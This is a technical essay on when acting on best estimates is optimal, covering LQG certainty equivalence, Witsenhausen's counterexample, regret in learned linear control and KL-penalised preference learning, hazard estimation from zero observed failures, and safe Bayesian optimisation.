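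Derpich and Yüksel built a counterexample from this case. The state starts as a normal variable with mean zero. The first measurement always reads 0, so the controller's estimate stays at zero. The second measurement reveals only whether the state is positive or negative. If the controller does nothing at first, the next state is equally likely to be on either side of zero, and learning its sign removes about 64% of the variance, the most it can. If the controller shifts the mean one standard deviation to the right, the sign will probably be positive, and learning it removes only about 44%. The action therefore affects future uncertainty, but certainty equivalence remains optimal because doing nothing is best for both control and information.

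Derpich and Yüksel's replacement condition has more practical use than the counterexample, which depends on an exact symmetry. The condition requires only that actions leave the estimation error unaffected within some set of policies that includes the optimal one and the certainty-equivalent one. Their example is a sensor that is exact while the state stays within a certain range and noisy outside it. An extremely large push would take the state out of range and so has a dual effect. But with bounded disturbances, the optimal controller always keeps the state within the range, so the noise outside it is irrelevant.

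Wang and colleagues found another case where certainty equivalence holds. Suppose the controller's belief about an unknown quantity has mean m and variance P, and its expected later cost is m² + P. An action that brings in information lowers the variance by some amount η. It also raises the average of m² by exactly η, because the mean will move when the information arrives. The two changes cancel, so the controller has no reason to depart from its best guess even though its actions affect what it learns. Wang and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, the later costs with this property are exactly those that satisfy a heat equation. Their result concerns one step at a time, and they don't prove that any full control problem has such costs at every step.

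### Unknown gains and Brainard's caution

Certainty equivalence can fail even with only one decision and nothing left to learn. Brainard (1967), in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, studied policymakers who are unsure how strongly the economy will respond to their actions. *The Effect of Uncertainty on Monetary Policy* (2000), a paper from the Reserve Bank of Australia, contrasts this with the uncertainty that most models of interest-rate policy had included, which came from shocks added to the outcome. With quadratic objectives and a known linear economy, these additive shocks leave the best interest rate unchanged.

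Suppose the outcome is b × u, where u is the action and b is an unknown gain with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5. The target is 10 and the loss is the squared miss. Certainty equivalence sets b to 1 and chooses u = 10. But the variance of the outcome is 0.25u², so a stronger action makes the outcome less predictable. The expected loss is

(10 − u)² + 0.25u²,

which is 25 at u = 10. Its minimum is at u = 8, where the loss is 4 + 16 = 20. The planner should deliberately undershoot.

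The penalty for ignoring the uncertainty grows quickly:

| Standard deviation of the gain | Best action | Expected loss of the best action | Expected loss of certainty equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 20 | 25 |
| 1 | 5 | 50 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 3.1 | 69 | 225 |

Doing nothing has a loss of 100, so acting on the best guess is no better than doing nothing when the standard deviation equals the mean, and it is worse when the standard deviation is larger.

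Uncertainty can also call for a stronger action. If the outcome includes a disturbance with mean zero and a standard deviation of 10, and its correlation with the gain is −0.8, the best action is 11.2. This is larger than the certainty-equivalent action because a stronger action now offsets part of the disturbance. A planner that scaled down all its actions when uncertain would move in the wrong direction here. It has to derive the correction from the joint distribution of the unknowns.

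Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, measured how much worse certainty equivalence performs in a problem with two decisions. The gain had a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.7, so its sign was uncertain. They estimated the expected loss for each first action from 10,000 simulated runs. When the penalty on control effort was small, certainty equivalence began with an action of 5.30 and had an average loss of 17.2, whereas the best first action was 2.46, with an average loss of 12.5. When the penalty was five times as large, the difference shrank to 18.2 against 17.2, because the penalty already limited the certainty-equivalent controller's action. In another case, with a mean gain of zero, certainty equivalence did nothing at first, because no action would have any effect if the gain equalled its mean. Its average loss was 24.1, against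 17.6 for a controller that acted and so learned the sign of the gain.

In all these examples, an unknown gain multiplies the planner's action, so larger actions increase the variance of the outcome. An unknown target only enters as an added term, so its variance adds a fixed amount to the expected loss, whatever the planner does.

### Two controllers with different information

LQG separation also requires that whoever acts later knows everything that was known earlier. Witsenhausen (1968), in *A Counterexample in Stochastic Optimum Control*, showed that separation can fail without this condition, even with linear dynamics, a quadratic cost and Gaussian noise.

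The initial state is random, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The first controller measures it exactly and can move it, for a penalty of k² times the squared distance. The second controller measures the new state with added noise of standard deviation 1, then tries to cancel the state, with no penalty for doing so. The total penalty is the first controller's penalty plus the square of whatever state remains. If the second controller also had the first one's measurement, the total would be zero, because the first could do nothing and the second could subtract the known state.

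Without that knowledge, the best pair of linear rules in the classic case, where σ = 5 and k = 0.2, has a cost of 0.96. Witsenhausen proposed that the first controller should instead move the state to +5 if it is positive and to −5 if it is negative, at a cost of about 0.40. The second controller can then tell +5 from −5 almost without error through noise of standard deviation 1, so the total cost remains about 0.40. The first controller's action also conveys information to the second, and a linear rule conveys it poorly.

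Witsenhausen proved that an optimal design exists but did not find it. Lu and Li (2026), in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, determined exactly when linear rules are optimal. If σ is at most 1/2, they are optimal for every k. For σ = 5, they are optimal only if k is at least about 1.98, roughly ten times its value in the classic case. When linear rules are not optimal, no formula built from finitely many algebraic operations and exponentials gives the optimal first rule exactly, though one may come very close.

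The failure also occurs without Gaussian noise. In *Is Witsenhausen's counterexample a relevant toy?*, Grover and Sahai (2010) considered bounded noise and disturbances chosen by an adversary. In both settings, rules that move the state to one of a set of separated values can beat linear rules by an arbitrarily large factor. They also argue that the core difficulty remains if the two controllers have a separate communication channel. A designer who splits a system into parts that hold different information therefore can't rely on LQG separation, even if each part on its own looks like a standard LQG problem.

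### Optimal for the model, fragile outside it

The theorem guarantees the lowest expected cost only if the model is exactly right. When the controller sees the full state, a system with a single actuator stays stable under the linear-quadratic rule even if the actuator is half as strong as the model assumes, or any amount stronger. Many engineers hoped for a similarly wide safety margin when an estimator supplied the state.

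In 1978 the control theorist John Doyle showed that it doesn't. Doyle's example has two state variables, one actuator and one noisy sensor. Let q be the weight on errors in the state, relative to a weight of 1 on effort, and let s be the intensity of the disturbances. The optimal controller becomes unstable if the actuator's true strength exceeds the modelled strength by more than a fraction

1/(df), where f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + s).

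The limit is 5.6% for q = s = 1, 0.7% for q = s = 100, and about 0.01% for q = s = 10,000. The limit in the other direction also shrinks towards zero. So the margin can be arbitrarily small, even though each of these controllers is optimal for its own model.

The margin shrinks as the designer puts more weight on errors and less on effort, so that the controller optimises its objective more aggressively. The estimator uses the model to predict the effect of each push, so if the actuator is stronger than the model assumes, a controller that pushes hard keeps acting on a wrong estimate. Doyle concluded that engineers have to test the margins of each design, and suggested adding fictitious noise when designing the estimator, which trades some optimality under the model for robustness. Each design still tolerates small enough model errors, so the example is consistent with certainty equivalence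 working well when a controller has estimated its model accurately from data.

Hansen and Sargent describe a more systematic response to a doubtful model. Their planner treats its model as an approximation and looks for a rule that performs well across a set of nearby models, as if an opponent were choosing the worst one. The planner still optimises first as if the future were known and then inserts forecasts, as Simon and Theil prescribed, but it takes the forecasts from a model deliberately distorted towards outcomes that would hurt it. Unlike under ordinary certainty equivalence, the size of the shocks now affects the action, because a wrong model can do more damage when shocks are larger.

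## Why small estimation errors can cost little

In Brainard's example, acting on the best guess did badly because the planner was very unsure of the gain. When an estimate is already good, acting on it often loses much less reward than you might expect from the size of its error, and sometimes loses none.

### Flat optima

Brainard's planner aims for an outcome of 10, assumes the gain is 1, and so chooses an action of 10. If the true gain is 1 + ε, the planner misses by 10ε, and its squared-error loss is 100ε². Reducing the error in the gain from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore reduces the loss from 1 to 0.01.

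Any smooth loss behaves like this near its minimum, unless the minimum lies at the edge of the allowed range. Let L(a) be the true expected loss from action a, with its minimum at a*. For a small deviation e,

L(a* + e) ≈ L(a*) + L′(a*) × e + ½ L″(a*) × e².

The slope L′(a*) is zero at the minimum, so only the squared term remains. If a parameter error of ε shifts the chosen action by about kε, the extra loss is about ½ L″(a*) k² ε². In Brainard's example, L″ is about 2 and k is about −10, so the extra loss is again about 100ε².

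Most of this loss comes from not knowing the gain, and careful planning can't remove that part. The table compares acting on the best guess with the best action that allows for the uncertainty.

| Standard deviation of the gain | Expected loss of the best guess | Expected loss of the best action | Avoidable loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 | 3.85 | 0.15 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.990 | 0.010 |
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.2494 | 0.0006 |

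Halving the standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.05 divides the total loss by four and the avoidable loss, which comes from ignoring uncertainty, by about sixteen. If s is the standard deviation, the best action is 10/(1 + s²), so allowing for uncertainty moves it by only about 10s². Loss changes little near the best action, so leaving out this correction adds a loss of roughly the correction squared, which is proportional to s⁴. A planner with a good estimate therefore usually gains far more from better data than from planning over the remaining uncertainty.

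A kink or a cliff in the loss removes this protection. If the loss is the distance from the target, it has a kink at the target, and an error of 0.1 produces a loss of 0.1. There is a cliff if a robot has to stop as close as possible to the edge of a platform, because misjudging the edge by a centimetre can make the robot fall and be destroyed.

### Clear margins

A system that picks one of several separate options can't make a slightly wrong choice in the same sense, but small estimation errors won't change its choice if the best option leads by enough. Suppose every option's estimated reward is within ε of its true reward r, and the best option's true reward exceeds every other option's by at least Δ. Then the best option's estimate is at least r(best) − ε, and every other estimate is at most r(best) − Δ + ε. If Δ is greater than 2ε, the best option still has the highest estimate, so the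 system picks it and the regret is zero.

If three options have true rewards of 3.0, 2.4 and 1.0, the best option leads by 0.6, so a system that picks the highest estimate still picks the best option when every error is below 0.3. With errors of up to 0.4, the first two estimates could be 2.6 and 2.8, and the system would pick the second option and lose 0.6 in reward. If every estimate is within ε of the true reward, the loss can't exceed 2ε, however close the options are. But the error bound has to cover every option, because the system could pick a single badly overestimated one, and such a bound gets harder to guarantee as the system searches more widely.

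When estimation errors are random and one response has a higher reward than another, the chance of choosing the worse one falls very fast as data accumulate. Suppose the rewards differ by 1, so that judges prefer the better response 73% of the time. A system that picks whichever response wins more comparisons is wrong 4.8% of the time after 11 comparisons, 0.02% after 51, and about four times in ten million after 101. The estimate of the reward gap improves far more slowly, because halving its typical error takes four times as many comparisons.

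### Linear systems with estimated dynamics

A controller for a linear system often has to estimate the dynamics from data. Consider a system with

next state = a × state + b × push + noise,

where the noise has variance 1 and the cost per step is state² + push². If a and b are both 1, the best controller pushes back by 0.618 for each unit of distance from zero, at an average cost of 1.618 per step. Now suppose the controller knows b but acts on a wrong estimate of a.

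| Estimate of a (true value 1) | Push per unit of distance | Extra cost per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 0.660 | 0.005 |
| 1.1 | 0.703 | 0.021 |
| 1.2 | 0.794 | 0.084 |
| 2.4 | 2.05 | unlimited |

Doubling a small error roughly quadruples the extra cost. But with an estimate of 2.4, each push overshoots by more than the original distance, so the state grows without limit.

Mania, Tu and Recht prove the general result in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*. If the estimated matrices are within ε of the true ones, and ε is small enough, the extra cost is at most a constant times ε². Their proof starts from an exact formula in which the extra cost is quadratic in the difference between the control rule computed from the estimates and the optimal one, weighted by how widely the state varies. They then show that this difference grows roughly in proportion to the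 error in the model. They also prove a quadratic bound for the case where the controller has only noisy sensor readings of the state.

The constant and the permitted error depend on the system, and no values work for all systems. If the true actuator is very weak and its strength is estimated as zero, then however small that error is, the estimated system may have no stabilising controller. Doyle's most aggressive designs likewise tolerate only tiny errors.

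Dean and colleagues had earlier proposed a robust method, which designs the controller to withstand every model within the error bounds. Its guaranteed extra cost is proportional to ε instead of ε², but the guarantee covers larger errors. Planning over uncertainty is therefore worth most while the estimate is still rough. Errors in the estimated dynamics typically shrink as 1/√N with N samples, so the extra cost of certainty equivalence shrinks as 1/N. With a hundred times as much data, that extra cost falls by a factor of 100, while the robust method's guarantee improves only by a factor of 10.

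*Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR* (Simchowitz and Foster, 2020) gives explicit constants. For the one-dimensional system above, its theorem applies to errors below about 0.0017 and limits the extra cost to about 6,700ε². The actual extra cost is close to 2.1ε², and the table shows that the quadratic pattern still holds at an error of 0.2. The proof establishes how the cost scales, but its constants are far too cautious for an engineer to use in deciding whether an estimate is good enough.

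Simchowitz and Foster mainly study a controller that learns while it works. It acts on its current estimates and adds random pushes of variance v to keep learning. Regret is the extra loss it accumulates over T steps. Leaving out constants, the pushes add v to the regret per step, or Tv in total. They also reduce the squared estimation error to about 1/(vT), so acting on the estimates adds about 1/v over all T steps. The sum Tv + 1/v is smallest at v = 1/√T, where it equals 2√T. For a million steps, each term is about 1,000. If the loss from acting on the estimates were proportional to the error instead of its square, the best balance would give regret of order T^(2/3), or about 10,000.

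Simchowitz and Foster prove that no method can bring regret down to the order of log T, which some researchers had conjectured was possible because the cost is smooth and strongly curved. The obstacle is that data gathered under good control do not reveal all the parameters. In the example, a controller that always pushes back by 0.618 moves the state to 0.382 times its old value, plus noise. A system with a = 1.31 and b = 1.5 would respond in the same way, although its best push is 0.683. The controller can distinguish the two systems only by departing from its rule, which adds regret of at least the order of √T. Learning can stall without random pushes, but simple ones achieve this order and the best possible dependence on the number of states and actuators.

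Wagenmaker, Simchowitz and Jamieson (2021), in *Task-Optimal Exploration in Linear Dynamical Systems*, extend the argument to other smooth losses. Given enough data from a stable linear system, certainty equivalence is the best way to turn that data into a decision, in the worst case over systems close to the true one and up to constant and logarithmic factors. The choice of which data to collect matters much more, because the loss is far more sensitive to errors in some parameters than in others. Wagenmaker and colleagues construct systems in which exploration aimed at the parameters that most affect the loss beats exploration aimed at overall accuracy by an arbitrarily large factor.

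### When the model can't fit the truth

All these guarantees assume that the errors shrink as data accumulate. *Nonasymptotic Regret Analysis of Adaptive Linear Quadratic Control with Model Misspecification* (Lee, Rantzer and Matni, 2024) analyses a controller that assumes the dynamics are a weighted combination of a few known matrices and learns only the weights, which is faster because there are fewer unknowns. But if no combination matches the true dynamics, part of the error never goes away, and the bound on regret includes a term proportional to T.

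In the one-dimensional example, an error stuck at 0.1 causes a loss of 0.021 per step, or 21,000 over a million steps. Errors that shrink with learning cause a total loss on the order of 1,000 over the same period. The quadratic effect still keeps the loss per step small when a small error is permanent, but that loss keeps accumulating.

The size of the linear term depends on whether the system's own noise reveals all the weights. If it does, the term is proportional to the square of the mismatch between the assumed and true sets of matrices. If the controller has to add exploratory noise, the bound is proportional to the square root of the mismatch. For a mismatch of 0.01, the square root is 0.1 and the square is 0.0001.

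Lee and colleagues also simulated a pole balancing on a cart, using one controller that learned 5 weights and another that learned all 20 entries of the dynamics. With mismatches of 0.1 to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, the first controller began with much lower regret, but the second overtook it in longer runs. The same happened when they learned the assumed matrices from data on five other cart-and-pole systems, which gave a mismatch of about 0.2. A flawed model can therefore be the better choice for a short task.

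### Preference learning with a KL penalty

The flat-optimum argument also explains how plain maximum-likelihood estimates can work in preference learning. Wu and colleagues analyse the KL-penalised objective with rewards between 0 and 1. They write η for 1/β, so a larger η means stronger optimisation. They need neither optimism nor pessimism, the usual adjustments for uncertainty. Optimism adds a bonus to uncertain responses so that a system collecting its own comparisons tries them, while pessimism lowers their estimated rewards when the dataset is fixed.

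The key step uses the closed-form solution, in which the ratio of a response's new probability to its reference probability is exp(η × reward) / Z, where Z is the average of exp(η × reward) over the reference policy's responses. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, both the numerator and Z lie between 1 and exp(η), so the ratio lies between exp(−η) and exp(η). With η = 1, a response that the reference policy gives 1% of the time ends up with a probability between 0.37% and 2.7%. This limit holds even if the fitted reward is badly wrong, but there is no such limit without the penalty.

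For small errors, the loss in the penalised objective is about η/2 times the variance of the reward error across the policy's responses. Wu and colleagues prove that for errors of any size, the loss is at most η times the mean squared reward error over the responses of another policy in the same family. They can't sample from that policy, but its probabilities are within a factor of exp(η) of the reference policy's. So a fitted reward that is accurate on average over the reference policy's responses is accurate enough over the other policy's too.

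Maximum likelihood achieves that accuracy. With n comparisons, its mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/n, and so does the loss. Reducing the loss to ε therefore takes on the order of 1/ε comparisons, while methods that learn without the penalty generally need on the order of 1/ε². For a loss of 0.01, ignoring constant factors, that is 100 comparisons with the penalty and 10,000 without it.

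In the online version, the system compares one response from its current policy with one from the reference policy in each round, then refits the reward. The loss in round t is roughly proportional to 1/t, so the total loss over T rounds grows roughly like 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/T, or log T. This sum is only about 14 after a million rounds. The system needs no exploration bonus because its policy always gives each response at least exp(−η) times as often as the reference policy does. In small simulations with six possible responses and η = 1, plain estimates led to only slightly higher total regret than optimistic ones.

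### How far the guarantee reaches

Wu and colleagues measure loss against the best penalised policy, which may be far from the best policy for the true reward. If the reference policy gives the two responses whose rewards differ by 1 equally often, the best penalised policy with η = 1 still gives the worse response 27% of the time. On average, it earns 0.27 less true reward than always giving the better response, but Wu and colleagues count its regret as zero. The failures that Zhu and colleagues found occur without the penalty, when the data cover some responses poorly.

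The factor exp(η) also grows quickly. It is 2.7 at η = 1 and about 22,000 at η = 10, and the bound for a fixed dataset contains its square. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate reward functions, the comparisons come from the reference policy, and the designers want a loss of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence. The theorem then asks for these numbers of comparisons:

| η | Comparisons that the theorem requires |
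|---|---|
| 1 | about 120,000 |
| 3 | about 20 million |
| 10 | about 78 trillion |

An effective η of 10 is not extreme. Under the Bradley–Terry model, one response can beat another at most 73% of the time if rewards span a range of 1, and at most 99.3% of the time if they span a range of 5. The limit on the probability ratio depends on the range divided by β, so a range of 5 with β = 0.5 gives a factor of 22,000.

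Wu and colleagues leave open whether the exponential factor is necessary for plain estimates, and their simulations went only up to η = 3. But an example shows that some of the difficulty is real. Suppose η = 10 and the reference policy gives a certain response once in 22,000 samples. If that response has a reward of 1 and all others have 0, the best penalised policy gives it half the time. A set of 1,000 comparisons from the reference policy would probably not include it, so the system could learn its value only by generalising from other responses. A system that failed to do so would lose 0.5 in true reward, but only 0.07 in the penalised objective.

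The proofs also require the true reward to be among the candidates. Otherwise the loss can level off above zero, as it does for a linear system with the wrong matrices. Wu and colleagues cover cyclic preferences (A over B, B over C, and C over A) using a model without rewards, but the constant for a fixed dataset then includes exp(8η).

### Picking only the top-ranked response

*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) keeps the same learning procedure but evaluates only the response that the fitted reward ranks highest. Regret is the true reward of the best response minus that of the top-ranked one. This turns a flat-optimum problem into a margin problem, because the system no longer has to get every probability right.

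In the two-response example, the expected loss from picking the winner after 51 comparisons is about 0.0002, while the penalised policy with η = 1 has a regret of about 0.01. After 101 comparisons, the figures are 0.0000004 and 0.005. Kang proves that the same pattern holds for larger problems. With a fixed dataset, expected regret falls exponentially with the number of comparisons. When learning is online, total regret stays below a fixed limit however long learning continues, because the expected losses in successive rounds shrink fast enough to have a finite sum.

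The proof assumes that, for each prompt, the true reward function and every one the system might fit each have a single best response that leads the others by at least a fixed margin. This excludes most practical reward models. If a model's parameters can vary continuously, moving between candidates with different best responses must pass through a tie. A continuous family can satisfy the condition only if all its members agree on the best response, which leaves nothing to learn. The theorem is therefore informative only for families with gaps between their members, such as a finite list of candidates.

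Kang's simulations suggest that fast learning can also occur when the theorem does not apply. They used six responses and a continuous family of reward functions, including one that scores all six equally, which violates the theorem's conditions. Regret in each round still fell to nearly zero well before round 100. With fixed datasets of up to 1,000 comparisons, an exponential curve fitted the decline in regret better than a curve proportional to 1/n.

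Even so, Kang had to search for a true reward with a clear margin. The program drew 20,000 prompts and rejected 46 randomly generated reward functions before it found one under which the best response scored at least 0.2 above any other on every prompt. A clear margin is harder to find with language models, since two wordings of the same answer can be almost equally good.

Near-ties break the exponential rate but do little harm. If all the errors are below 0.05, the system can choose wrongly only on prompts where the margin is below 0.1, and each wrong choice loses less than 0.1. If 5% of prompts have such small margins, the average loss is below 0.005. An error on an unusual response that few comparisons resemble is much more dangerous. Kang's conditions rule out such errors because, under them, enough comparisons of typical responses identify the correct reward function for every response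 the reference policy can give. A reward model that is accurate only on typical responses has no such guarantee. Always picking its top-ranked response also removes the KL penalty's limit on how often the system gives unusual responses.

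## Hazards and repeated risk

A hazard is the probability of irreversible harm per exposure to a danger, or per unit of time. A system can learn a hazard from data much as it learns a reward, but the estimate is harder to use if the system will face the same danger many times. The probability of surviving n exposures to a hazard p is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is not linear in p when n > 1, so the argument for replacing an uncertain reward with its mean doesn't apply to an uncertain hazard.

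### Fifty safe trials and a hundred more

Suppose a delivery robot has driven down a steep ramp 50 times without falling. A fall would destroy it, and its next job requires 100 more descents. Every descent has the same unknown hazard p, the probability of a fall, and the planner starts with a uniform prior, which treats all values of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

The maximum-likelihood estimate of p is zero, because there have been no accidents, so a planner that uses it expects the robot to survive with certainty. The posterior mean is 1/52, or about 1.9%. Plugging that into the formula gives (51/52)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.14. The correct calculation averages the survival probability itself over the posterior, whose density is 51(1 − p)⁵⁰:

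average of (1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 51/(51 + 100) ≈ 0.34.

So one point estimate is far too optimistic here and the other is too pessimistic.

Using the posterior mean of p underestimates the probability that all n descents are safe because of Jensen's inequality. The function (1 − p)ⁿ is convex in p, so its average over several values of p is at least as high as its value at the average p. After 50 safe descents, the probability that the next one is safe is 51/52. If it is, the probability for the one after that rises to 52/53, and so on. The probability that the next 100 descents are all safe is therefore 51/52 × 52/53 × … × 150/151, which cancels to 51/151. The plug-in calculation uses 51/52 every time, so it ignores the evidence that each safe descent would provide.

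| Further descents | Maximum likelihood | Posterior mean, plugged in | Full posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 98.1% | 98.1% |
| 10 | 100% | 82.3% | 83.6% |
| 100 | 100% | 14.3% | 33.8% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 4 in a billion | 4.9% |

The posterior mean is exact for one descent and close for ten, but useless for a thousand.

These differences can change the decision. Suppose a second ramp has a known hazard of 1.5%. The robot is more likely to survive a single descent on this ramp than on the first (98.5% against 98.1%), but less likely to survive 100 descents (22% against 34%). If it has to commit to one ramp, the second is better for up to 33 descents and the first for 34 or more. No single figure for the first ramp's hazard would lead to the right choice for both 1 descent and 100.

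Using the mean gives the exact survival probability again if each exposure has its own independent hazard. If the robot drives once down each of 100 different ramps, whose hazards are independent and have the same posterior, its survival probability is 0.14, because the average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages. Surviving one ramp is then no evidence about the next. With ten such ramps and ten descents on each, the survival probability is 0.17.

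The posterior mean is also enough if the robot can get up and carry on after each fall, with a fixed penalty per fall. The expected number of falls in 100 descents is then 100/52, or about 1.9, whatever the shape of the posterior.

### The rule of three

Doctors face the same problem when a complication has never occurred. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) remind surgeons who report no complications that the true rate could still be as high as 3/n after n operations. This "rule of three" approximates the upper end of a 95% confidence interval when n is above 30. The upper end is the complication rate p at which n operations would all be free of complications only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

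For the ramp, the limit is 3/50, or 6%. Using it avoids treating zero accidents as zero hazard, but it is a poor input for further calculation. With a hazard of 6%, the robot would have only a 0.2% chance of surviving 100 descents, compared with 34% under the full posterior.

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining such limits gives a more pessimistic result than the stated 5% level implies. Suppose a machine has two parts, and each has worked 50 times without failing. Adding the two limits gives an upper limit of 12% on their combined hazard, but with uniform priors, the posterior probability that the combined hazard exceeds 12% is only about 1.3%.

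A cautious estimate of an input can even produce an incautious answer. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) describes the case of Smith's newborn daughter, Casey. She was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Her disorder affects about one baby in 250,000. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the false-positive rate is zero, which would make it certain that she had the disorder. The rule of three gives a high estimate of 0.023%, which puts her probability of having it below 2%. Winkler and colleagues used a prior based on expert advice and got a posterior mean of 1/14,000, which puts the probability at 5.3%. The high estimate therefore understated the danger to Casey. The posterior mean was the right number to use because the question concerned a single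 test.

Winkler and colleagues also show how much the estimate depends on the prior when no events have been observed. In one of their examples, 167 patients receive a new contrast agent for X-rays and none has a serious reaction. The rule of three gives a limit of 1.8%, while a prior centred on the old agent's known risk of 0.15% gives a 95% limit of 0.11%. In the ramp example, switching to the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, puts more weight on hazards near 0 and 1 and raises the probability of surviving 100 descents from 34% to 58%. Using the full posterior corrects the error of plugging in a mean, but the result still depends heavily on the choice of prior, even after fifty clean trials.

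### Uncertain rates over long periods

In continuous time, the probability of surviving to time t under a known, constant hazard λ is e^(−λt). Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) point out in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* that the constant discount factor usual in reinforcement learning matches a belief that the agent faces such a hazard.

Sozou showed in 1998 what happens when the hazard is uncertain. If its prior is an exponential distribution with mean k, the average probability of surviving until time t is

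1 / (1 + kt).

This is called a hyperbolic curve, and it resembles the way people and many animals discount delayed rewards. It falls quickly at first and then more slowly than any exponential curve. The ramp's survival probability after n more descents is 51/(51 + n), which is the same curve with k = 1/51.

Fedus and colleagues show that when an uncertain hazard is drawn once at the start of each episode, every policy has the same value as it would in a hazard-free problem with rewards discounted by the average survival curve. A planner can therefore replace its distribution over hazards with that curve, but not with a single constant hazard rate. It still has to update the curve as time passes, because survival is evidence of a lower hazard. With Sozou's prior, surviving until time t lowers the mean hazard from k to k/(1 + kt). A planner that restarts the original curve at every step ignores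 this evidence.

Weitzman found the same pattern with uncertain interest rates in economics. In *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* (1998), he argues that planners should average the discount factors rather than the rates. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be 1% or 5% a year. Over 100 years, the two discount factors are 0.368 and 0.007, with an average of 0.187. The average rate, 3%, would give only 0.050. Almost all of the 0.187 comes from the low rate, so the effective rate for a short delay beyond year 100 is about 1.07% a year. Weitzman proves that the effective rate approaches the lowest possible one as the horizon grows. In *Declining Discount Rates* (2014), Cropper, Freeman and colleagues consider whether the US government should adopt declining rates, as the UK and France have done.

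If the 1% and 5% are hazards, a system that has survived for 100 years has a 98% probability of facing the lower one. A planner that uses the mean hazard of 3% throughout undervalues outcomes late in a long mission.

### Limits on the hazard

When a hazard rate is uncertain, averaging over its possible values gives a higher probability of long-run survival than using the mean rate. Under safety rules, the same uncertainty is often a reason to refuse an action.

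Suppose a new machine has a 90% chance of having a hazard of 0.1% per use, and a 10% chance of having a design defect that makes the hazard 4.1%. The mean hazard is 0.5%, so the machine passes a rule that limits the mean to 1%. It fails a rule that requires 95% confidence in a hazard below 1%, because that confidence is only 90%.

If 1,000 machines of this design are each used once, the expected number of accidents is 5, averaged over whether the design has the defect. All the machines share the same hazard, so the expected number is 41 if the design has the defect and 1 if it doesn't. A limit on the mean hazard controls the average over both cases, while the confidence rule limits the chance of ending up with a defective fleet.

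If each use is worth 1 and each accident subtracts 50, the confidence rule gives up 0.75 on average for every use it prevents. A risk-neutral planner with accurate probabilities and the correct penalty for accidents wouldn't need the rule. The rule makes more sense when designers can't agree on a penalty, particularly want to avoid the 41 accidents, or doubt their probabilities.

In control engineering, a chance constraint is a requirement that must hold with at least a given probability. When the probabilities are uncertain, the requirement specifies both a probability and a confidence level. For example, *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) guarantees, with confidence at least 1 − κ, that each safety constraint holds with probability at least 1 − ν. In the machine example, ν is 1% and κ is 5%.

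Checking a chance constraint requires the posterior's spread as well as its mean. Suppose the safety margin, which must be positive, has a normal posterior with mean μ and standard deviation σ. It is positive with at least 95% probability only if μ − 1.64σ is above zero. A system that checks only whether μ is above zero can accept actions that are barely more likely to be safe than unsafe. *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (2024) uses an even looser test, judging safety by an optimistic upper bound so that its method can search more widely. This is acceptable only if the required probability of safety is below one half.

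### Learning without unsafe trials

A system that tunes a robot or a medical device must try new settings before it knows whether they are safe. SafeOpt, which Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, starts from at least one setting known to be safe and expands outwards. It models the unknown score as a Gaussian process, which gives every untried setting a mean and a standard deviation that is smaller near settings already tried.

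SafeOpt certifies a new setting only if, for some setting already certified,

lower confidence bound − L × distance ≥ safety threshold,

where L is the fastest rate at which the score can change. Say a patient's comfort score must stay above 0 and can fall by at most 2 per unit of distance. If the estimated score at a tested setting is 4, with a lower bound of 3, SafeOpt certifies settings up to 1.5 units away. Using the estimate itself would extend this to 2 units, and some of the extra settings could be unsafe if the true score were 3. Among the certified settings that might be the best or might help to certify others, SafeOpt tries the one it is most uncertain about.

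Sui and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, SafeOpt never tries an unsafe setting and eventually finds one close to the best that it can reach safely. The setting it finds may be much worse than the best safe setting overall, because SafeOpt won't cross a band of unsafe settings to reach a better region. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) applies this kind of rule to mobile networks.

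The guarantee depends on confidence bounds that hold at every setting and in every round at once. Calculating them requires an upper limit on the function's norm, which measures how large and irregular the function is, and engineers rarely know such a limit. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, report that every implementation they knew of used a rule of thumb instead, such as a fixed width of two standard deviations. When they ran SafeOpt 10,000 times with that width on a randomly generated function, it tried an unsafe setting in 2,862 of the runs. But the bounds that most of the theory relies on are often so wide that the system can't explore at all.

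Fiedler and colleagues propose a version whose safety depends on a known limit to how fast the function changes, rather than on the norm. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) reports that engineers have applied this approach to steering controllers for cars. This limit is easier to reason about than the norm, but engineers have to know it beforehand. They can't safely estimate it by experiment, because the trials would already have to be safe.

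### A cautious but plausible theory

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) apply the idea of a cautious bound to AI systems in general. They study a guardrail that blocks any action whose estimated probability of harm is above a limit. They compare its task to consulting a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory of the world. Averaging the members' predictions fails if the correct member is in the minority. Following whoever predicts the most harm is safe, but it lets members with absurd theories veto actions. They propose following the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible.

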